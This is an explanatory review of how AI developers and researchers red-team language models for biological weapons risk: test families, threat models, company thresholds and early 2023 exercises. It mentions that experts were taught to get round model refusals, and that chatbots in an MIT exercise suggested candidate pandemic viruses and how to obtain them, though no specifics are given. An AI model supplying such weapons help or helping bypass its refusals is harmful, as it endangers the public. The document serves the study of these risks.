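# Red-teaming language models for biological risk: what published studies test, how, and on what assumptions

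## What biological red-teaming of a language model involves

Biological red-teaming of a language model means testing how much the model could help someone trying to cause biological harm. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they learn from very large collections of text. The companies that build them run these tests, usually before a release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profits such as SecureBio and think tanks such as RAND run their own. The results appear in research papers or in system cards, the reports developers publish with their models on the models' abilities and safety tests. Some companies call these model cards or model reports.

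AI models trained on DNA sequences or protein structures instead of text also raise biological concerns, but they need different tests. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that methods built for language models, such as a bank of written questions, do not work on these biological models.

### Dual-use biology

Much of biology is dual-use, which means the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Pannu and colleagues write that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to the public, and that the worry is about a small part of it, above all work that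 could start a pandemic.

A student whose cell cultures keep dying even though she followed the textbook procedure needs someone to look at what she did and guess what went wrong. That kind of help draws on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing. A language model that has this knowledge, as a good supervisor does, can help her finish her project sooner, but it could also help an attacker, whose experiments fail for similar reasons. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that lack of the right expertise is one of the major reasons past attempts to make bioweapons failed.

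Most of the tests aim to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools such as web search already allow. The size of that risk is disputed. Early sceptics held that a chatbot could tell an attacker nothing that a search engine would not. Jasper Götting, also of SecureBio, answers in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a stark difference between getting the whole answer at once and hunting, probably without success, for its pieces. A separate doubt is whether an attacker could act on the information. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, objects in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that unleashing a deadly agent takes much more than having the right genetic material. An attacker would also need equipment, time and materials, which a chatbot does not supply.

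### Red-teaming in the strict and the loose sense

In the strict sense, red-teaming is testing a system by acting as an adversary would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) briefly traces the term from military war games to cybersecurity. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a practice close to this sense at Microsoft, where the red team imitates real attacks on a complete product, and contrasts this with safety benchmarks run on the model alone. A strict red team for biology would try to get dangerous help from a chatbot as the public uses it, with every filter and account check running.

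People who test for biological risk often use the word more loosely, for any test of dangerous capability. The *Issue Brief* on red teaming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledges that the term lacks a clear definition and then adopts a broad one: a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. One of its examples shows how broad this definition is. In 2023 Anthropic had biosecurity experts question its models for more than 150 hours through a special interface without the monitoring that runs on its public product. The company taught them to get round the model's refusals, but the main aim was to learn what the model could supply to an attacker, and the exercise hardly tested the finished product's defences.

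*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveys red-teaming across the industry and calls it a useful "big-tent idea", but one that comes close to "security theater" when offered as a cure for every risk. The two senses of red-teaming, testing a model's capabilities and attacking its safeguards, can give opposite results for the same model. A model with a great deal of dangerous knowledge and strong safeguards appears dangerous on a capability test, but may still withstand a team of attackers.

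### The four families of test

The Frontier Model Forum, in a taxonomy of biological safety tests, divides the methods into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. It helps to split the controlled studies by whether the participants write a plan or do the work, which gives four families:

- In expert probing, specialists question a model at length, follow up its answers and judge how far those answers would help an attacker.
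- In a planning exercise, people play the part of attackers and write a plan, some with the model and some without it, and judges rate the plans.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, usually marked automatically, on which the model normally works alone.
- In a practical trial, people carry out laboratory or computational work, some with the model and some with only the tools they would otherwise have.

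Practical trials and planning exercises with a comparison group are both uplift studies. They measure uplift, which is how much better people with the model do at a task than people without it. Some practical trials take place in a wet lab, where people handle biological materials, and others on a computer.

Benchmarks are the most common method. Of the 18 public sources from 2023 and 2024 in the Forum's list, twelve involve a benchmark, six a red-team exercise and six a controlled study (six combine two methods). Testers can run a benchmark on every new model at little cost. The drawback is that benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

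### The seven choices

The designer of a test in any family has to make seven choices. Many published results don't state all of them. In response, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard of 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. The reasons it gives for each criterion are a good guide to why the choices matter.

Red-teaming starts with a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, with what agent, by which steps and with what resources. STREAM gives an invented example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science education and about $15,000. A test built around that group is little guide to the risk from a state laboratory. Pannu and colleagues recommend that testers name general capabilities in the threat model rather than list particular pathogens.

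Nobody can safely or lawfully carry out the dangerous tasks, so testers use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills. The format of the questions also affects a model's score. Multiple-choice questions narrow the possible answers and can contain accidental clues to the right one, so a model may do well on them but poorly when it has to write out a procedure. However, some designers have found questions with an unknown number of correct options harder than open-ended ones, because fluent writing in an open-ended answer can hide gaps in a model's knowledge.

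The task may be performed by the model alone, a novice with the model, a student, or an expert. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices using a model often did worse than the model alone, because they failed to get the best out of it.

Testers also choose which version of the model to test. The public version may refuse some requests, in which case the test measures refusals as well as ability. Many testers use a helpful-only model, a version without training to refuse harmful requests. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both. They note that OpenAI's o1 model scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safety measures than without them, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also impairs the model somewhat. The version tested also depends on elicitation, the use of prompts, tools,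 time or further training to bring out a model's full ability. Work that McCaslin and colleagues cite found that a single elicitation technique can raise a model's performance to the level of considerably larger models.

The baseline is what testers compare the result with, such as the performance of people using web search, an expert's score or an earlier model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, makes precisely specified human baselines one of its seven design principles and argues that nobody can interpret what a new model adds without them. The term "expert" needs particular care because it may mean a virologist with twenty years in the field or someone with a doctorate in a neighbouring subject.

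Scoring covers what counts as success and who judges it. A test can report the average answer or the best one, and the best matters because a single dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. Using another model to grade the answers can also bias the results, since automated graders have given higher marks to models from their own family.

The last element is the threshold, the result at which the testers will draw a conclusion. The firmest conclusions rule out a dangerous ability, by showing that the model lacks it, or rule it in, by showing that the model has it. One test can seldom do both. In another of STREAM's examples, a score under 60% on an easy multiple-choice test rules out expert-level troubleshooting, while a higher score means only that more testing is needed. A test's threshold differs from a developer's capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company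 has said it will add safeguards. The two can be only loosely linked. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's current policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps beginners with serial dilution, a routine technique in which a person fills a row of tubes so that each is ten times weaker than the one before. In place of a threat model, the developer assumes an untrained person working alone, whose main obstacle is lack of practical skill. Sixty adults with no laboratory experience each have an afternoon to prepare one row of six tubes, using food colouring in water. Thirty use the helpful-only version of the model, and thirty use ordinary web search as the baseline. A row passes if all six tubes are within 10%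 of the right strength. The developer announces beforehand that it will add safeguards if the model raises the pass rate by 25 percentage points or more.

With the model, 18 of the 30 pass (60%), compared with 12 (40%) with web search. The uplift is 20 percentage points, so the developer reports that the model stayed below its 25-point threshold. The table changes one of the seven choices at a time.

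| Choice | Changed to | Invented result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A trained technician in a team | 60% against 40%, as before | Uninformative: technicians can already do this |
| Task | Written questions about dilution | 80% correct against 40% | 40 points, above the threshold |
| Who performs it | Biology students | 28 of 30 against 27 | 3 points, almost no uplift |
| Version | A public model that declines most laboratory questions | 13 of 30 against 12 | 3 points, almost no uplift |
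| Baseline | No help of any kind | 18 of 30 against 3 | 50 points, twice the threshold |
| Scoring | All six tubes within 5% | 6 of 30 against 2 | 13 points, though three times as many pass |
| Threshold | Act if over half of those with the model pass | 18 of 30, as before | Above the threshold, on the same data |

The original finding is also imprecise. The standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is √(0.6 × 0.4/30 + 0.4 × 0.6/30), or about 0.126, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +45 points. The result is compatible with a model that gives no help and with one that far exceeds the threshold. To bring the top of the interval below 25 points with the same pass rates, the developer would need about 740 people in each group. Unless the developer specifies whether the estimate or the whole interval has to fall below the threshold, the same trial can be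 read as reassuring or inconclusive.

*AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory were assessing in 2024 how OpenAI's GPT-4o helped people with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive and using a centrifuge. Two other studies reached different results about novices, but both can be right because they tested different kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with 153 novices working in a laboratory, found no significant uplift.

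### The observation by Pannu and colleagues

In their 2024 preprint *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that the few published biosecurity studies of AI models tested for different risks and made different assumptions about which threats to guard against. They attributed this to a lack of agreement among developers and policymakers about which features or uses of a model raise the risk most. The latest evidence they had was two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024, in which people playing attackers planned no significantly better with a language model than with a search engine. Even these two studies differed, as only one used a model without safeguards. In the version published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in 2025, they repeated the remark about differing risks and assumptions,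 but wrote that the studies had "mainly", rather than "only", assessed language models.

Far more studies exist now. *BioTIER* (2026), a refusal benchmark, reports that most leading AI firms run their own biosecurity evaluations. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* offers a little evidence that this growth has brought agreement, since it finds that companies' wording overlaps more for their lower biological thresholds than for their higher ones. But private tests are hard to compare. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that methods and results are often too opaque for outsiders to know what a test measures. Some of that secrecy has a good reason, since test questions and answers can be an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if published.

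Pannu and colleagues found that the first few studies tested for different risks on different assumptions, but it remains open whether the larger body of studies still does. A comparison can start with the attackers that the testers had in mind.

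## The threats the tests assume

Testers who measure whether a language model helps with biological weapons can have different threats in mind. One group may be thinking of a student working alone to copy a known agent, and another of a funded team designing a new one. Threat models differ in the attacker, the agent, the stage of the attack, the scale of harm and the role of the language model.

### The five lines of difference

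The assumed attackers range from novices to states, with trained individuals and funded groups in between. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) compares a state with a small cell of extremists. The state starts with a great deal of scientific knowledge and would ask a model detailed questions about the latest techniques. The cell would probably settle for a simpler agent and ask basic questions about getting or making it. The same model could help the cell a great deal and add little to what the state's scientists already know.

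The word "novice" covers people with very different levels of training. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which students with no scientific training played the attackers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's capability thresholds, defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A biology graduate would count as a novice under that definition, but would start with much more relevant knowledge than those students.

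The agent may be known or novel, and it may or may not spread from person to person. Pannu and colleagues give most weight to agents that spread between people, because a pandemic keeps growing until something stops it. They accept that toxins and non-transmissible pathogens can also hurt large groups of people, but consider that harm self-limited. The choice of agent also limits who the attacker could be. According to a table that Peppin and colleagues adapt from a 2018 report of the US National Academies, creating a new pathogen takes a well-resourced team with deep expertise in several technologies. A test about novel agents therefore assumes a fairly strong attacker, even if the testers don't mention one.

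An attack runs from the idea, through acquisition and production, to release. Many tests cover only the early part, where information matters most. Ackerman and colleagues point out that every stage also involves non-biological work, such as choosing a target and keeping the plan secret, and that these choices affect the biological ones. They also treat the decision to attack as part of the process. Access to a capable model may make someone more confident of success, so it could change what people intend as well as what they can do.

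OpenAI calls harm "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed a few hundred people would not qualify unless it also gravely injured many more or did that much economic damage. Pannu and colleagues prioritize larger harms, namely pandemics and outbreaks of similar reach among animals and plants.

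The last line is what the model contributes: information, help when an experiment goes wrong, a new design, or work it carries out on its own. Jonas Sandbrink's 2023 paper *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* draws the best-known distinction. It argues that language models mainly make existing knowledge available to more people, while biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data, mainly extend what skilled people can do. On this view, language models increase the number of possible attackers, and design tools increase the harm that the most capable attackers could do. The distinction has become less clear since 2023. Pannu and colleagues describe efforts to add chatbot interfaces to protein design software, which would give less experienced users access to both kinds of help, and they note that no published study had tested such combinations.

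Peppin and colleagues found the evidence very unevenly spread across these roles. Most published work in 2024 dealt with information from language models or with design tools. They found few empirical studies of laboratory troubleshooting and no public ones on using AI-written code to direct automated laboratories.

### The thresholds in developers' frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that developers' safety frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers and notes that most outline dangerous levels of capability to check test results against. But the threat models differ in how those levels are worded.

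OpenAI has two biological and chemical thresholds, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two, one for non-novel weapons and one for novel weapons. The explainer *CB Threat Models* calls the first CB-1, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to Anthropic's documents, calls the second CB-2. The table compares the key wording of these four thresholds with the description of CBRN scenarios in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which applies the company's Frontier Safety Framework to that model.

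| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic, CB-1 | Anthropic, CB-2 | Google DeepMind, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "An expert", or nobody if the model works alone | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "A well-resourced team" without a world-leading specialist | "Threat actors", depending on the scenario |
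| Agent | "Known biological or chemical threats" | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector"; for a model working alone, also a regulated agent | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
| Stage | "Create" | "Develop", or the full engineering or synthesis cycle | "Create/obtain and deploy" | "End-to-end agent design and deployment" | Depends on the scenario |
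| Scale of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or comparable economic damage | Could cause millions of deaths | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | "Severe scale" |
| Model's role | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | To "enable" the expert, or to work "without human intervention" | To "significantly help" | To "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | "Meaningful uplift" |

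OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describe nearly the same attacker, a person with some technical education who wants a known type of weapon. But OpenAI's definition covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers using it. If the definitions are read literally, a model that helped a biology graduate make a known agent but gave no help in releasing it would reach High but not CB-1. A test of laboratory skill can therefore cover most of what OpenAI needs to know, but only part of what Anthropic does.

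Neither company puts a number on how much help a model must give. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The same objection applies to Anthropic's phrase "significantly help". Two testers could use the same company's definition, run the same trial and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

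The higher thresholds differ more. OpenAI considers what an expert could develop with the model, while Anthropic considers a team that lacks an expert of the rarest kind. Anthropic's footnotes describe a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international universities, and suggest that the missing specialist would be one of perhaps hundreds in the world. A model that let such a team do without the specialist would reach CB-2, but whether it also reached OpenAI's Critical threshold would depend on whether a recent doctorate makes someone an expert, which OpenAI does not specify. A model could also reach Critical without a human attacker, by completing the work itself using connected laboratory equipment.

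The two companies also measure the added risk from different starting points. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines stay fixed as new models are released. If testers compared each model only with its predecessor, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous one without any single model appearing to add much.

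Google DeepMind builds its scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, then estimates the harm that would follow if the model helped the attacker in each. In July 2026 the company said no model had reached its critical capability level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from the harm, an approach the company calls outcomes-led, and defines catastrophic outcomes in three domains, one of which is chemical and biological.

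### Changes in the wording

Readers need to know the date of any report on whether a model crossed a threshold, because the companies have rewritten their thresholds several times. Pannu and colleagues quote an earlier version of OpenAI's framework in which a model reached Critical if it enabled "anyone" to create a known CBRN threat. In the current version, helping people with basic training create known threats counts as High. The difference is large in practice because OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, but must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

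Anthropic's older policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The October 2024 version, as summarised in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, called for the ASL-3 standard once a model had higher-risk capabilities such as developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons, and "ASL-3" now names a set of protections that Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on. An early measure of the danger was much narrower than today's wording. Pannu and colleagues conclude from documents of the Claude 3 period that a model crossed Anthropic's line if it improved accuracy on advanced weapons-related questions by 25% compared with using Google alone.

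In May 2026 Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons as well. ConductAtlas records that the earlier text covered help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic calls the new text a clarification. But the change matters for testing, because giving useful help to a team that already has an expert is easier for a model than replacing the expert. A result could therefore meet the old threshold and not the new one.

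OpenAI may change its wording next. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which largely dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using both biological levels at the end of October, when it rated a new biology model High, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

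### Testing for capabilities or for pathogens

Pannu and colleagues argue that tests should measure general capabilities, such as the ability to make a pathogen spread more easily, rather than what a model knows about each organism on a list. Governments have long used such lists to regulate dangerous biology.

One of their reasons is that modern biotechnology is modular, so people can use part of one organism to give a new trait to another. A model could fail every question about the organisms on a list and still help someone make an unlisted one dangerous. They also worry that a list gives people a false sense of security and makes them less watchful for new risks. They cite a National Academies report which concluded that it is futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. They grant that a list gives a clear rule that is easy to follow, and that it remains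 useful for controlling who may possess or export an actual organism.

They choose which capabilities to test by starting from the categories US policy already uses to identify risky laboratory research and describing an AI counterpart for each. Capabilities that could help cause a pandemic come first, because testing a model for every possible accident or misuse would take too much work. They acknowledge that this ranking departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common, less serious events.

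Pannu and colleagues were more critical in the 2024 preprint of the same paper, where they called "bioweapons planning" an insufficient question for a test because it is ambiguous, leaves too much out and is hard to extend beyond language models. They wanted to know whether a model makes large-scale harm more likely "regardless of human intent", which includes harm from laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The journal version omits this passage but keeps the underlying complaint, saying that Anthropic's early threshold seemed to focus on weapons development rather than specific capabilities.

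The criticism of planning tests is persuasive, since two people can mean quite different things by a good plan, but testing capabilities instead has its own difficulties. The paper acknowledges that its capabilities are generic and that someone still has to translate them into tests. The testers will then need some organism or harmless stand-in to ask about, so they still have to choose examples, though the choice is less visible. A capability score also leaves out the attacker. The ability to redesign a pathogen on a computer matters much more if the user has a laboratory and a trained team than if the user has neither.

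### Testing the parts of an attack

Ackerman and colleagues, who work at the private firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, begin with the attacker. They fault existing benchmarks for asking unconnected questions, ignoring differences between attackers, and leaving out the non-biological parts of an attack.

They object to unconnected questions partly because the total score can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 25 of 100 questions correctly. If those 25 are scattered across biology, they may be of little use to anyone. If they all belong to one task and cover it fairly completely, the model can guide an attacker through that task. A tester who takes the 25% score as a sign of weakness would underestimate the risk in the second case. A tester could also overestimate a model's progress. If 20 of the 100 questions depend on one underlying skill, a model that acquires it gains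 up to 20 points, and a single improvement looks like broad progress.

Their remedy is a hierarchy with five levels, which they call the Bacterial Biothreat Schema because the pilot covers only bacteria:

- Categories are the broad activities that make up a biological threat, such as producing an agent.
- Elements are the parts of a category, such as early small-scale production.
- Tasks are the specific jobs within an element, such as working out what staff the attackers need.
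- Queries are the questions that an attacker might have to answer to complete a task.
- Prompts are the exact words that a tester types into the model, and one query may need several.

Every prompt belongs to a query, a task, an element and a category, so a tester can add up the results at any level. A developer might find, for example, that its model helps little with production and a lot with organisation, and choose its safeguards to match. To measure marginal risk, the authors want prompts whose answers an attacker could not get from ordinary search tools. They make an exception for information that is available but scattered, because a model that gathers it much faster than a person would still provide uplift.

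The schema is open to the objection Pannu and colleagues raise against predicting attacks, which is that a test built from the steps its designers thought of will miss any others. Ackerman and colleagues concede much of this. As far as they know, nobody who has helped develop a benchmark has planned or carried out a biological attack, so designers must reason from past cases, and real attackers may be more strongly motivated to find an unexpected route. Ackerman and colleagues argue that a structured account of the threat is still better than thousands of loose questions. They also raise a problem with no easy answer: the prompts that would help a low-skill attacker may be identical to a harmless beginner's, so a test that covers such attackers well can end up measuring how helpful the model is to students.

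The two proposals overlap despite the argument over lists. Neither is a quiz on named pathogens, and a tester could include a capability such as increased transmissibility in a schema of tasks. They differ mainly in which attacks they put first. Pannu and colleagues rank threats by their consequences. Ackerman and colleagues insist on including low-skill attackers, whom they consider more likely to try, more likely to benefit from a model's help and still able to do substantial harm.

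Whether to prioritise pandemics or contained attacks depends on how likely and how deadly each is. If a pandemic would kill 10,000 times as many people as a contained attack, the contained attack would have to be more than 10,000 times as likely to cause more expected deaths. This favours putting pandemics first unless they are extremely improbable, but the probabilities are largely guesswork. Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because of the lack of historical and empirical data, and uses them only to rank scenarios and indicate rough magnitudes.

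### Whether the threat models have evidence behind them

Peppin and colleagues question the basis of both approaches. They argue that determining whether a model increases biological risk requires a sound theory of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that theory. They reviewed the public evidence in 2024 and found both lacking.

For language models, Peppin and colleagues examined four exercises in which people used a model to plan or gather information for an attack. One had no comparison with the internet. Two were small studies from 2023 and 2024 that found no significant benefit. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not fully publish the statistics. Peppin and colleagues conclude that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. That conclusion is stronger than the studies support, because small studies can miss a real difference. Pannu and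 colleagues had already warned against treating the early results as definitive. They noted that in one of the studies, experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning, though not significantly.

The stronger part of the case concerns the steps that come after someone obtains the information. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that linked access to a language model with success in those steps. They want testers to analyse the whole chain of steps.

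Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has four independent steps, and the attacker's chances of completing them are 50%, 10%, 10% and 20%. The chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1%. If a model raises the first figure to 90% and changes nothing else, the total rises to 0.18%. A test of the first step alone would show a very large effect. The overall chance would still be under one in 500, but it would have nearly doubled, which could matter to someone worried about a catastrophe. A developer can't tell from a study of the first step which of these facts should guide its decisions, because that depends on the other three figures and on how many people try.

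Peppin and colleagues argue that design tools were unreliable outside simulations, that training data for them were scarce and expensive, and that only states or other sophisticated users could turn their output into a real organism. Pannu and colleagues partly agree, and considered only one of the example capabilities they list to be fully realised and scientifically validated in 2025. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that tests should be developed before the capabilities arrive.

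OpenAI gives a similar answer to the demand for evidence. In a footnote to its framework, it grants that past experience is an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. This is a fair argument for safeguards, but it does not support a particular threat model, since one can take precautions against many imagined attacks without evidence about which is most likely.

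Newer studies have met part of the demand, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect among novices on computer-based tasks, which weakens the claim that language models add little to what the internet already provides. The laboratory trial with 153 novices tested some of the later, practical work and found no significant effect, which is closer to what Peppin and colleagues would have expected. They did not regard their conclusion as permanent. They described the harm as a future risk, not an immediate threat, and called dismissing the possibility of AI-related biological risk "irresponsible".

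### Why the assumptions differ

Some of the causes are on record, because testers give their reasons. Others are inferences from the pattern of who tests for what.

What testers can measure has a documented effect on which threats they test. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can build or adopt tests that follow the potential for harm. It also gives priority to biological tests over chemical ones, and uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category. Safety limits the choice too. As Pannu and colleagues explain, confirming that a dangerous biological design works means making it, which risks an accident, and the US government has asked for proxy tests instead. Cost has probably also pushed the field as a whole towards written questions and the early stages of an attack, though this is an inference.

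Researchers have also stated their views about likely attackers. Anthropic justifies its well-resourced team as realistic for a real-world threat, and Ackerman and colleagues argue at length for including small extremist groups. These are judgements about rare events, and people who know the same history can reasonably disagree.

The year of a test matters because the models keep changing. In the April 2025 edition of its framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, but that this would soon change. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and expects to revise it further as knowledge of capabilities and threat models advances. The earliest studies may have tested planning and information because chatbots could do little else at the time, but this is an inference.

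Some companies have told the public that they withhold their tests because of information hazards, Pannu and colleagues report. Ackerman and colleagues rely partly on earlier experiments of their own that they cannot describe because of confidentiality agreements and security concerns. Testers who cannot see each other's scenarios have little chance to adopt or correct them, so secrecy probably helps differences in their assumptions persist, though this effect has not been documented. Pannu and colleagues suggest a private system through which developers could share their tests with one another and with governments.

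The influence of an institution's mission on its threat model is almost entirely inferred. The Pannu papers, which have several authors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, put pandemics first and count accidents as well as attacks. Ackerman has written on terrorism with unconventional weapons, and his team's schema includes target selection and secrecy. Developers need a threshold for adding safeguards, and they write their threat models in that form. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has authors employed by Cohere and Mistral, which build language models and could gain from lighter testing requirements. Its authors also include academics and researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, and readers can check its argument against the studies it reviews.

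## Open-ended probing by experts

In open-ended probing, a specialist decides what to ask next as the testing proceeds. The developer may supply a threat model, but the specialist fills in much of it from experience of which steps are hard and what kind of answer would make them easier. The method needs no question bank or volunteers, and developers used it early. In the Frontier Model Forum's list of published biological tests, the only 2023 entry from a developer is OpenAI's expert testing of GPT-4.

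### How a campaign works

OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its major models since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chooses these testers, what access it gives them and what it does with their findings.

OpenAI staff generally choose the initial fields to test, because they have seen the model's early results. Ideally they pair each field with a starting question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In the natural sciences, testers look for cases where the model makes risky work faster, cheaper, more accurate or possible with less expertise. OpenAI then recruits individuals, academic groups or specialist firms with relevant knowledge, and they can broaden or refine the plan.

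The version of the model that experts receive depends on the aim of the test, and a version without safety training may be hard to use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) notes that experts struggled to get useful results from the base model, which had learned only to predict text. The company therefore focused on an early version that could follow instructions and on the version it planned to release. A drawback of testing the finished product is that the public already has it by then.

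Experts question the model in a long conversation. A tester might pose as a student whose cell cultures keep dying. The model lists possible causes. The tester says which ones she has ruled out, adds a misleading detail, and checks whether the next suggestion still makes sense. A typical question bank would score only the first answer. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gives another reason for long sessions: causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of risk.

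Testers then write up what they found. OpenAI commonly asks for the prompts and answers or the whole conversation, the type of problem, a risk rating (such as low, medium or high), and the reasoning behind the rating. OpenAI staff decide whether the answer breaks a company policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. They can also turn the testers' prompts into an automated test. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to produce many more prompts from the testers' examples, then checked automatically that the system refused or rewrote the unacceptable ones.

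This procedure does not require the company to act on a tester's rating. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming also needs outsiders to set thresholds and some way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers.

### Three exercises from 2023

Three early accounts appeared in 2023. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March. In June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at MIT. Anthropic published its account in July.

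| | OpenAI, GPT-4 | MIT class | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | More than 50 experts, mainly from thirteen fields, one of them biological risk | Three groups of three or four people without scientific training | "Top biosecurity experts", number not given |
| Time | Recruitment began in August 2022 | One hour | Over 150 hours in six months |
| Assumed user | States or others seeking weapons | A non-expert trying to cause a pandemic | A "bad actor" of unstated skill |
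| Comparison | Same questions put to search engines | None | None |

OpenAI's testers examined whether GPT-4 could supply the information needed to develop, acquire or spread nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They found that research was faster with GPT-4 than with a search engine, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. The testers chose the questions themselves and compared the two tools rather than groups of people using them.

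OpenAI picked its testers for their expertise, but concluded that the information would be most useful to individuals and groups without formal scientific training. The time a specialist saves is a poor measure of what a beginner would gain. A beginner might gain more, because finding the information without the model would have been harder, or less, because they would not notice mistakes. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the model's answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and the errors often looked persuasive. The testers also failed to get the model to engineer new biochemical substances.

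In the MIT exercise, students without graduate-level scientific training questioned the chatbots, though they had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. In an hour, the chatbots together suggested four viruses as possible causes of a pandemic and gave advice on how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

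That conclusion goes well beyond what an exercise with at most twelve person-hours and no laboratory work can show. The paper states that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the process of reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. The paper relies on what each group reported at the end, without detailed records of the conversations, and its methods section calls the exercise qualitative and not rigorous. Judging the results also took specialist knowledge. The authors recognised that the chatbots had left out an important requirement for one of the viruses, an omission that a student with no background in biology would probably have missed.

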